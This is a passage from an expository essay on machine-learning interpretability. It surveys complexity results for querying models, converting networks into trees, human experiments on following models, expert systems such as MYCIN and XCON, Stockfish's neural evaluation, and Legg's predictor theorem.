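Limiting the number of linear models does not make these questions easy. Suppose one model checks whether a total is at least 1,000 and another checks whether it is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 1,000. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues used this problem to prove that two linear models are enough to make the fewest-changes question hard. Their hardness proof for finding the smallest set that fixes the output uses five. Counting completions is already hard for a single linear model.

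Other models reputed to be interpretable have similar problems. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) covers decision lists and decision sets, which consist of if-then rules. Finding an input change that alters the output is hard in the parameterized sense, even when a small change would be enough, so limiting the search to small changes probably doesn't keep the computation manageable.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied the explainable boosting machine and other models that add up one curve per input. If every input has only a few possible values, a computer can tabulate the curves and find the fewest changes in polynomial time, even if a neural network computes each curve. If the inputs are continuous, the problem stays easy for smooth curves but becomes NP-complete when neural networks or groups of trees compute the curves. So a model made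 of neural networks can be easy to query if each network handles only one input and that input has few values.

### Rewriting a network as a tree

If trees are easier to query than networks, an obvious idea is to convert the network into a tree. Aytekin (2022) argued in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that this is possible for any network with piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs. The tree gives exactly the same outputs as the network, and Aytekin concluded that it makes the black-box view of networks obsolete. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that the conversion is possible for feedforward ReLU networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops.

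The conversion works because each unit outputs either its weighted sum (on) or 0 (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to a linear formula. The tree tests the units one by one, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of converting a network into a decision tree. The network has one hidden unit, which outputs the input x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The three output scores are 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's value, and the network selects the option with the highest score. If x is 0 or less, it selects option 1. If x is positive, it selects option 1 up to 0.001 and option 3 above that. The tree has only two tests and three leaves.

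The tree's rapid growth is a problem. A network with d ReLU units has up to 2ᵈ activation patterns. Three units give at most 8, but 64 could give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and current language models have far more units. However, many patterns never occur, and the paper's algorithm leaves out branches that no input can reach. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, its trees grow only polynomially with the width of the network.

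But the guaranteed limit on the tree's size has the number of inputs as an exponent, so doubling the width of one hidden layer multiplies the limit by 4 with two inputs, by 16 with four, and by 2⁷⁸⁴ with the 784 pixels of a small image. The researchers tested the method on two simulated control tasks, one with two inputs and one with four. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute. An automatic checker then verified the trees up to 21 times faster than the networks on the first task and up to twice as fast on the second.

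Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the same growth to represent large trees with small networks. They showed that M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the leaves share the network's weights, and they trained such trees by training networks.

Even a small converted tree lacks much of what people like about trees. An ordinary tree for the fraud problem might test whether the card bought jewellery. If the small fraud network used ReLU units, its tree would test something like whether 0.8·petrol + 1.3·jewellery − 0.4·age + 0.2·sex is greater than 0.5, a quantity nobody has a name for. The fast answers available for ordinary trees are also lost, because two tests of this kind on one path can require an exact total, just as two linear models can. Converting a large network to an equivalent tree therefore gives an auditor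 neither readable tests nor faster answers.

### Programs and exhaustive checks

Ordinary programs do worse than neural networks by this standard. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

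The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose an auditor had a tool that could determine whether any program would ever approve a purchase. To find out whether an unrelated program P stops, the auditor could write a new program that runs P and then approves every purchase. The new program approves purchases only if P stops, so the tool could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

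No algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave identically, but one can for ReLU networks, though it may be slow. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that comparing two networks takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of layers from two upwards.

A fixed feedforward network always stops, so if it has finitely many possible inputs, one can in principle run it on all of them. The same is true of a program with limited loops, such as the restricted Collatz program. Rice's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finitely many states. In practice, though, a real computer has far too many states to check.

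In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then checked the networks on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. This took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Four numbers was the longest input for which this check was feasible. A language model that distinguishes 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of only 20 fragments, which is too many to check this way.

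They then worked out how the networks did the task. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number that is one less, and copies the number that gets the most attention to the output. Using part of this knowledge, they proved that the networks were at least 95.3% accurate on average, with only about 34 million operations per network. A proof that used more of it needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70% accuracy. The networks also contained small irregularities that nobody could explain, and a valid proof has to allow for their worst possible combination.

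Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs seemed to require more knowledge of how the network worked. This is some of the best evidence that the amount of computation needed to answer questions about a network is related to understanding it. The proofs also illustrate a limit of the hardness results, which rule out a fast method that works for every network. An investigator who understands one particular network may not need such a method.

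### From computing costs to human understanding

Ranking programs below neural networks is hard to accept as a judgment of interpretability, because programmers read and correct programs every day. They can because they write programs to be followed, and almost never write the ones that make Rice's theorem true. Barceló and colleagues' results for networks have the same weakness, since they concern the worst cases and training may never produce anything like the museum network. Still, verification took far longer for Bastani and colleagues' Pong network than for their tree, so the gap does appear in at least one trained system.

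The theorems also measure the difficulty of a query relative to the size of the model, without accounting for how large a model has to be for the task. A majority vote among 41 people needs a linear model with only 42 numbers. The smallest decision tree for it has about 538 billion leaves. A decision diagram, which can merge branches with the same running totals, needs 441 tests. Finding the fewest changes takes time proportional to the size of the tree, which counts as easy in the table but is still slow with 538 billion leaves. A fair comparison between a tree and a network that perform equally well would have to include such differences in size.

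Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, propose a measure based on size alone. They count the parameters a model needs to make a prediction: nodes in a tree, inputs in a linear model and connections in a neural network. By this count, the small fraud network, with 15 connections, is simpler than the 31-node tree for Pong, even though trees as a class are easier to query. The count is rough, because a single prediction uses only one path through a tree, but it lets researchers compare size and accuracy across different kinds of model. When Jo and colleagues held all models to the same standard of fairness, their trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new data than the best complex models.

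An answer that is quick to compute can still be useless, because all of the questions allow each input to change while the others stay the same. In the hospital model with 1,040 inputs, a computer could quickly find the fewest changes that would alter a diagnosis. But those changes might include raising a patient's last heart rate while leaving the first reading and the difference between the two as they were, which is impossible.

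Variable names don't affect how much computation these questions take, but if the names were replaced with Wentworth's random strings, the bank's customer would learn only that k8z should have been 0. The questions also concern only inputs and outputs, so even a full set of answers would not tell anyone what a unit in the middle of a network stands for. The proofs therefore don't address Wentworth's main question, which is about grounding. On structure, they show an advantage for trees and linear models over networks of similar size, but it would take experiments with people to show how much this helps a human reader.

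## Tests of how well people follow different models

Several teams have tested whether people find some kinds of model easier to follow than others, usually by showing them a model and asking them to predict its output. This comes close to measuring what Lipton calls simulatability. The results support part of the usual ranking, with trees the easiest to follow, but some were surprising.

### Working through a model by hand

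For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The researchers kept the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort.

For each model, people first worked out whether it would output yes or no for a given input. They then predicted its output after a small change to one of the numbers. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for redoing them.

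The researchers used artificial data so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. There were at most five inputs, named with letters, and the problems were simple enough for each kind of model to reach 100% accuracy on test data. Half of the correct answers were yes, and half of the changes altered the answer, so guessing would score 50% on either task.

People were given the decision tree as a flow chart. For logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding everything up and putting the total through the S-shaped curve with a calculator. For the neural network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with a page for each layer. The paper describes a single hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet it reproduces has two such layers.

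| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees did clearly better than the other two models on both tasks, probably because following a tree requires only the comparisons along one path, whereas the other models require arithmetic with every input. Nearly a quarter of people still got the tree wrong.

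Logistic regression scored only four percentage points higher than the network on the original input, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 28 tests they had considered. They suggest that the gap may be small because the worksheets were similar. Each worksheet breaks a model into small sums, so someone who can work through one model can work through the other, given more time.

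People did more clearly better with logistic regression than with the network after the input changed, when their score on the network was no longer distinguishable from guessing. In a linear model, a person can multiply the change by its weight and adjust the old total. In a network, the change may pass through several units and switch some of them on or off. In the reproduced worksheet, for example, input a falls from −85 to −89. All three units in the second hidden layer were already off, with totals of −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06. The change increases the values of the active units in the layer before, but the weights from those units to the second layer are all zero or negative, so the second layer stays off and the answer is still no. Someone who notices this can skip the arithmetic, but they have to keep track of the signs across two layers.

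The inputs had only letters for names, so suggestive labels can't explain why the tree was easier to follow. This answers part of Wentworth's argument, but not the part about grounding, because the letters stood for nothing in the world.

### How many steps people can manage

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. A decision tree uses three operations for each branch an input passes through and two more at the end, so a path with 5 branches takes 17 operations and one with 10 takes 32. People's accuracy in following trees fell clearly as the number of operations rose. This result supports the choice in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* to limit the depth of its standard decision trees so that people can simulate them.

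For the other two models, people took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy showed no clear trend. Every network needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of model from that of the number of operations. People consistently failed at the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. Slack and colleagues say they don't know whether people would have done equally badly with a tree or linear model that needed that many.

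Some people spent over half an hour on a network, and the researchers suspect they kept going for fear of losing their pay. The team had planned to include problems with ten inputs, but dropped them after seeing how long people took in a pilot study.

### Whether a visible formula helps people catch errors

An official who relies on a model's advice needs to notice when it is wrong, as well as to know what it will output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In its simplest form, the model was:

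price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some people saw this formula, while others saw only its predictions. Two more groups used a model with eight inputs, and only one of these groups saw its weights. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, both models gave the same prediction after rounding, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the prediction. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. When making their own estimates, people did not follow the two-input formula more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights, although most would have made better estimates by accepting the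 model's predictions.

The test ended with some strange apartments, including one with a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives a price of $1,516,000 for it, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

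In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the visible weights no longer made a difference. The researchers suspected that the model's details had distracted people from the apartment's details. To test this in the fourth experiment, they warned some people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected less of the error, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

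The researchers call this information overload, which seems a strong term for a formula with two inputs. But the effect of the warning suggests that people had overlooked the odd apartment, rather than noticed it and trusted the formula anyway.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible formula to design this test. They saw that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms, so they looked for apartments where this would lead to bad predictions. They note that the search would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula thus helped them find the model's faults, even though it hindered people who were trying to price apartments.

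### Simple models against random forests

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, according to *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025). In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether users would agree that random forests are hard to interpret. They surveyed 168 people working in education about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 people working in property about models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000.

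Each participant used one supposedly interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest. Some of the forests came with SHAP diagrams, which show how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house and pick the input that most affected the model's predictions overall.

On both tasks, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the forests. They also report no difference in how well people felt they understood the models or in how confusing people found them. Their statistics contradict the claim about confusion, because people in both surveys rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing.

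The averages also hide differences between individual models. In the housing survey, people who saw the linear formula or the forest without SHAP were significantly worse at predicting their model's output than people who saw the tree. People who saw the forest with SHAP did about as well as those who saw the tree. In the education survey, none of the models differed significantly from the tree on this task.

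The tree did worst when people had to pick the most important input. In the housing survey, 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 chose the size above ground and 20 chose the house's grade, so at most 30 can have been right. Many picked the input at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch. The mistake is understandable, but an input tested lower down can matter more overall if the tree uses it often.

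This is weaker evidence for black boxes than it seems. All the participants had already seen how important each input was to the model, and the forms shaded the more important inputs darker. They could therefore pick the most important input without understanding the forest, and a tree diagram could only distract them from an answer already on the page. The researchers also admit that the question confused people, because it showed a particular student or house but asked about the model as a whole.

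### Predicting a model without understanding it

Meaningful names may have helped people predict the forests' outputs. A teacher who sees a low first-year grade can guess that a model will predict failure for the student, without knowing how the model works. Bell and colleagues compare this to using a television without knowing how it produces a picture. But guesses based on common sense will fail when the model departs from common sense, and an auditor most needs to find those cases.

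Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people correctly predicted the behavior of some algorithms 85% of the time and others only 54% of the time. The predictable algorithms met three conditions: people already had the concept behind the algorithm, the concept was a single idea, and the algorithm applied it much as people would. They found no evidence that meeting only one or two conditions helped. If this holds generally, a complicated system that closely follows a familiar idea may be easier to predict than a short formula that doesn't.

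A high score on a prediction task doesn't prove that people understand the rule, either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict how an AI would classify graphs of measurements over time. The correct rule concerned local peaks and troughs. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct explanations and predicted at least 80% of the outputs, 12 could state the rule, nine stated a wrong one, and two said they had seen no pattern. In a group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the right rule, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy. Some of this mismatch may be because such a rule is hard to put into words.

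### From small models to large ones

These experiments are mostly relevant to comparisons between systems that perform equally well. Slack and colleagues used problems that every kind of model could solve. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues presented nearly the same predictions in different ways, so they tested the value of seeing inside a model, not the difference between kinds of model. Bell and colleagues chose models typical of public policy work, and the models' accuracy differed by at most five percentage points. None of the three studies matched trees, linear models and networks for size, and only Slack and colleagues included a neural network.

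Equal performance was possible because the tasks were easy enough for small models. Performance was unequal in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, where the task was to predict household income from survey answers. A tree small enough to read accounted for 28% of the variation in new data, while a combination of 500 trees accounted for 55%. An experiment that gave people both models would be comparing models that differed in performance as well as readability.

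The three experiments also used short tasks and a few inputs that people could identify by a letter or an everyday name. Large systems have none of these features. Slack and colleagues count 62 operations for a path through a tree with 20 levels, which would take about six minutes at ten operations a minute. At the same rate, the multiplications for a single diagnosis by the hospital network would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

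So the tree's advantage in tracing a single decision would probably grow with size. But someone who had traced one path would still know little about the rest of a large tree. None of these experiments examined what a unit inside a network stood for, so they did not test Wentworth's claim about grounding.

Larger studies with people would be difficult to run. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that researchers have therefore started giving explanations to language models instead of people and asking them to predict another model's output. According to the paper's subtitle, these language models can bypass the explanations. A language model might predict the output correctly from its own knowledge of the task, and its score would then not show whether the explanation could have helped a person.

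## Whether large human-written programs can be understood

The experiments with people used models small enough to fit on a sheet of paper. For large systems, the evidence comes mainly from people who had to explain, repair or extend programs that others wrote. Expert systems, for example, reached their conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. If a system is interpretable when people write it in readable pieces, expert systems should have been easy to understand.

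### The rules in MYCIN

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used a doctor's answers to its questions to estimate which organisms might be causing a patient's serious infection, and recommended drugs. One of its rules, slightly simplified, applies if the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It then suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.2, or a third bacterium.

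MYCIN's designers wanted doctors to be able to question the program. When it asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times. The replies showed that the answer would help settle whether the patient was immunosuppressed, which would help settle whether the patient had received corticosteroids, which mattered because of the rule above.

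Few systems have had a more transparent structure than MYCIN, but this transparency helped little when Clancey built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. As he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, GUIDON could show students each rule but couldn't explain why the rule was correct or why MYCIN considered one possibility before another, because nobody had recorded those reasons.

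Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is one line long and anyone can apply it, but MYCIN did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that the rule puzzled him so much in his first months on the project that he wrote an essay asking why it was difficult to understand.

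The missing reason matters in unusual cases. If a child might die without tetracycline, a doctor who knows that the rule against it is meant to prevent stained teeth can decide to break the rule. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would do more harm than the infection.

### Conditions that look alike

Conditions within a single MYCIN rule can also serve different purposes despite having the same format. Another rule suggests two possible organisms if the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN's developers assumed that children aren't alcoholics, so they included the age condition to spare the doctor a pointless question. A student might instead conclude that being over 17 makes these organisms more likely. The first three conditions mainly control when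 MYCIN considers the rule, and only the last, alcoholism, is the medical evidence that the rule is about.

Each condition is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but a reader can still misunderstand the rule because the purpose of each condition is missing.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also misleading. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded housing and alcohol, and then whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. There was no medical reason for this sequence, though a student could easily look for one. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. The order of conditions within a rule, by contrast, often reflected a sensible plan. Clancey had to reconstruct this plan from the program by drawing a diagram of how the rules depended on one another. He found that MYCIN first established whether there was an infection, then what kind,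 and only later which organism was responsible.

Some of MYCIN's terms also changed meaning as the program grew. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory sample. The program still performed correctly, so nothing forced its authors to notice. Even the certainty numbers combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. These are failures of grounding in a hand-written program, which supports Wentworth's argument that names in large programs gradually stop matching what the parts do.

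### Asking the authors

A MYCIN rule had authors who could explain it, unlike an unnamed neuron. One rule had a table linking five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to different certainties for bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. An expert summarised the rule for Clancey by saying that low protein suggested a viral infection and high protein one of the others. The expert then gave the underlying principle that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production.

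Clancey and his colleagues used such conversations to reorganise MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated the diagnostic plan separately from the medical facts. They needed many hours with the original authors to unravel the rules. They also found that physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons only slowly and tentatively. Clancey thinks experts skip the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from one patient to the next. An author can therefore write a good rule without having its justification in mind.

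Adding the justifications as extra steps in the diagnosis might not have improved the program. Many of the steps in an infection, such as the route an organism took through the body, can't be checked directly, and doctors often infer them from the diagnosis. A doctor who always reasoned through the full process would be slow. Clancey concluded that it might be difficult or impossible for one set of rules to be both an efficient method of diagnosis and a model of disease.

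In his 1993 notes, Clancey describes such explanations as design rationales that people construct afterwards. They don't prove that a rule is correct, but they help later readers interpret and improve it.

MYCIN was still much easier to understand than a large neural network. Anyone could find the tetracycline rule, and a pharmacologist could explain the reason for it in one sentence. With a neural network, an investigator would first have to find which weights affect prescriptions for children. MYCIN shows that readable parts are not enough for understanding a system, but they make it much clearer what to ask.

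### Maintaining XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts would fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 changed rules per working day. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) reports that the rules drew on a database of about 20,000 parts.

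XCON's individual rules were easy to read. In Neumann's paraphrase, one rule applies when XCON is assigning a power supply, a certain kind of module is in a known position in a cabinet, the cabinet has room, no power supply is available, and the required voltage and frequency are known. The rule then finds a suitable power supply and adds it to the order.

The program as a whole was much harder to follow, because a rule could run whenever its conditions were true, wherever it appeared in the code. Suppose one rule puts a power supply in the last free space in a cabinet and another puts a memory board there. If both rules apply, the result depends on which runs first, and a programmer can't tell that by reading either rule alone. The programming language had general strategies for choosing between rules, and XCON's developers also added conditions to the rules that named the current task,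 so that only the rules for that task could run.

Over the years, developers used various tricks to force rules into the right order, which made the code inconsistent. They also wrote rules that served more than one situation, so someone changing a rule couldn't be sure of its original purpose. In a trace that Neumann reproduces, XCON started the task of assigning a power supply six times within 200 steps, at different stages of filling the cabinets. A developer who changed a rule for that task to fix a problem at one stage would have to consider the other five.

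XCON still performed satisfactorily as it became harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call its maintenance "a nightmare" and say a major difficulty was that people had not clearly specified each rule's purpose.

DEC responded by developing a new language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. RIME let developers group rules by task and state the method for each task. For example, a method might propose several options, eliminate unsuitable ones, carry out the best and review the result. RIME's templates also limited the kinds of rules people could write. Neumann blames the earlier trouble on using a language poorly suited to defining the definite order of steps that the job needed.

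This diagnosis counts in favour of programs, because it identifies a specific fault that engineers could try to correct. DEC already knew what the 20,000 parts were and which pieces of code concerned power supplies. But XCON also shows that structural transparency can decline as a program grows, even when every line remains readable. A person who understood each of XCON's 6,200 rules would still not know how they would behave together.

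### Studying a computer chip as if it were a brain

Clancey could reconstruct MYCIN's plan because he had access to its rules and its authors. This would be much harder for someone who had only recordings of a working system, even if the system's design were clear.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested popular methods of neuroscience on a classic microprocessor. Many neuroscientists believe that larger recordings of the brain, analysed with advanced methods, will reveal how it processes information. But nobody yet knows how the brain does this, so nobody can check whether the resulting explanation is correct or complete. People understand the microprocessor at every level, so Jonas and Kording could compare what the methods revealed with how the chip actually works. They could also perform any experiment they liked on it.

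A simplified example shows why this comparison is useful. Researchers can study a brain region by damaging it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Suppose a researcher tries this on a chip that adds binary numbers, by disabling the circuit that carries a 1 from the last column to the next. A program that only adds 1 to even numbers still works, because those sums have nothing to carry (4 + 1 is 100 + 1 = 101 in binary). A program that adds 1 to odd numbers fails. It computes 5 + 1 as 4, because 101 + 1 becomes 100 instead of 110.

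The circuit performs the carry in addition, and would do so for any program that needed it. The experiment correctly showed that the second program needs the circuit, but the investigator might wrongly conclude that the circuit belongs to that program or represents odd numbers. To discover its actual function, the investigator would have to compare many additions or look at how the circuit connects to its neighbours.

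Researchers who study neural networks face the same difficulty when they disable a neuron and see which outputs change. If their description of the neuron is wrong, the method may be at fault rather than the network. If a method can't recover the design of a chip, its failure on a neural network is weak evidence that the network has no understandable design. A method that works on a chip might still fail on a neural network, because engineers divided the chip into parts with separate functions, and training need not divide a network this way.

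The chip is one of the best understood machines to an engineer who has its design documents, but someone with only measurements of its wires has to start almost from nothing. Some of the advantage that human-written systems have over networks therefore comes from the records people keep about them, and a program that has lost those records loses part of that advantage.

### How programmers spend their time

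Working programmers usually have the source code, but they still spend much of their time understanding it. Xia, Bao and colleagues note in *Measuring Program Comprehension* that developers in earlier studies spent up to half their time on this. Most of those studies took place in controlled settings or had few participants, and they recorded only activity inside programming software. Xia and colleagues designed a large field study of professionals that also covered their use of other applications.

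Developers spend considerable time reading code, but this doesn't show that programs are hard to interpret in the way that neural networks are. They read because they usually learn enough to fix a fault or add a feature, without having to understand the whole program.

Comments, the notes that programmers leave in code, can help people understand a program, but experiments have had mixed results. Some found that comments improve understanding, some that they harm it, and others that they make little difference. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* found that comments tend to appear alongside large, complex and hard-to-read code in every programming language and project it examined. This may help explain the mixed results, because a simple comparison could make comments look useless or harmful, just as a medicine could look harmful because the people who take it are sicker on average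 than those who don't.

Even experts can misjudge a large program when they have little time. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code that reused an old on-off setting. The setting had once activated a routine the firm no longer used. One of the firm's eight servers still had that routine because somebody had failed to install the new code there. When the market opened, that server began sending a flood of unintended orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them run the old routine too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

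Knight's staff had access to every line of the program and still misunderstood it during the failure. Because they had the code, investigators could later explain the loss completely, tracing it to one reused setting and one incomplete installation.

### Two ways to judge a chess position

Stockfish, a free chess engine, is a rare example of a program in which hand-written rules and a neural network have done the same job. It chooses a move by looking ahead through millions of possible continuations and estimating how good the resulting positions are. Until 2020 it made these estimates using rules that people had written.

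The rules gave points for features that chess players would recognise, such as extra pieces, freedom of movement, a safe king and pawns with a clear path to promotion. Most features had one value for the middle of the game and another for the end, and Stockfish blended the two totals:

score = p × middlegame total + (1 − p) × endgame total

where p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. If an advanced pawn were worth 0.2 in the middlegame and 1.0 in the endgame, for example, it would add 0.6 halfway between them. A user could print the contribution of each group of features and see whether Stockfish preferred a position because of its pawns or its king.

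People named the features, but many of the numbers came from automatic tuning, in which developers kept the values that won more games. A reader could see how much an advanced pawn was worth but find no reason for that exact value.

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, introduced a small neural network for judging positions. Its inputs are easy to read, since each one records the squares of a king and one other piece. With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece, the network has about 41,000 inputs. It combines them into several hundred intermediate values that have no names, and then into a single score. The network learned from positions that Stockfish had scored using the hand-written rules that the network would replace.

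The developers said the new version would typically win at least ten times as many games as it lost against Stockfish 11, though other improvements also contributed. For a while Stockfish used both methods, using the rules for positions where one side was far ahead. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023, and version 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first without it.

This is good evidence that readability can reduce performance. Experts had refined the hand-written rules for years, and chess is a fixed game with a vast supply of test games, yet the network still outperformed those rules. Rudin's examples of simple models that match complicated ones come from tables of meaningful inputs, whereas the value of a chess position depends much more on how the pieces combine.

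The loss of interpretability was limited, however, because even with the hand-written rules, a printed score explained only why Stockfish rated a position as it did. It usually chose a move because millions of other lines had turned out worse, too many for anyone to read. People still write the search by hand, so anyone can inspect its method in both versions, but knowing the method has never been enough to predict the engine's moves.

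### Programs that language models write

Language models can now write large programs, which makes the line between programmed and learned systems less clear. These programs are ordinary code, with names, modules and comments. A person can read them, search them and change one line at a time. In structural transparency, they have the same advantages over a neural network as human-written programs.

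There may be nobody who understands why a large program works as it does. Clancey's team needed many hours with MYCIN's authors to understand its rules, and the authors sometimes struggled to justify a rule even though they understood the medicine. XCON became difficult to change when its developers no longer knew what individual rules were for. An owner who accepts a large program from a language model without reading it starts out not knowing what its parts are for.

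The owner can ask a language model to explain the code. Like design rationales in Clancey's account, the explanation may help someone interpret the program, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct. The same is true of a comment generated along with the code. If the code counts every disputed purchase as fraud, a comment that reads "detect fraud" will repeat the mistake.

Tests and specifications do more to make up for the lack of an author. An owner who can state what the program should do can check its outputs without knowing how it produces them, and can check each module separately if the modules have clear tasks. This works less well for cases that nobody thought to specify. For instance, testing Knight Capital's new code on a correctly updated server would not have exposed the problem with the company's old routine.

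Rapid change also makes a program harder to understand. DEC's developers struggled when about 3,100 rules changed each year, even though people wrote those changes and could discuss them. If a language model can rewrite a module in minutes, an owner's understanding of the old version may become useless before anyone has relied on it. A fair test of whether owners understand such programs would be to ask them to predict the effects of a change, or find the cause of a fault, without help from the model that wrote the code.

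## Whether the difficulty comes from the subject matter or from the network

XCON's developers had to handle about 20,000 computer parts, and no programming language would have reduced that number. Similarly, 1a3orn thinks neural networks are hard to read because human text covers the whole world, so anything that predicts it well has to be complicated. If so, changing the network would do very little to make it easier to read. Researchers can test this by changing the network while keeping the task the same, or by studying networks that do very simple tasks.

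### A predictor as complex as what it predicts

The closest thing to a proof of 1a3orn's claim is in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). Legg asked whether a short program could learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity. A sequence here is an endless string of 0s and 1s, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. A predictor reads the string so far and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it always guesses right. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

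The proof takes a predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last digit it read. The sequence starts with 1, because the predictor guessed 0. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence, and the predictor gets every digit wrong.

The same method works on any predictor p. A program for the defeating sequence only has to run p and reverse each guess, so it is longer than p by a small fixed amount c:

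complexity of the defeating sequence ≤ complexity of p + c

If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it cannot learn must have complexity above n, so the complexity of p must be greater than n − c. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, so this lower bound is nearly exact.

Legg's theorem applies to Bayes nets, hand-written programs and neural networks alike, which supports 1a3orn's argument. But "complex" here means long even in its shortest form, and long things can be easy to read. A telephone directory can't be compressed into a few lines, yet anyone can look up a number in it. The Collatz program, by contrast, is short but unpredictable. The theorem sets a minimum length for a predictor but doesn't limit how clearly someone could organise it.

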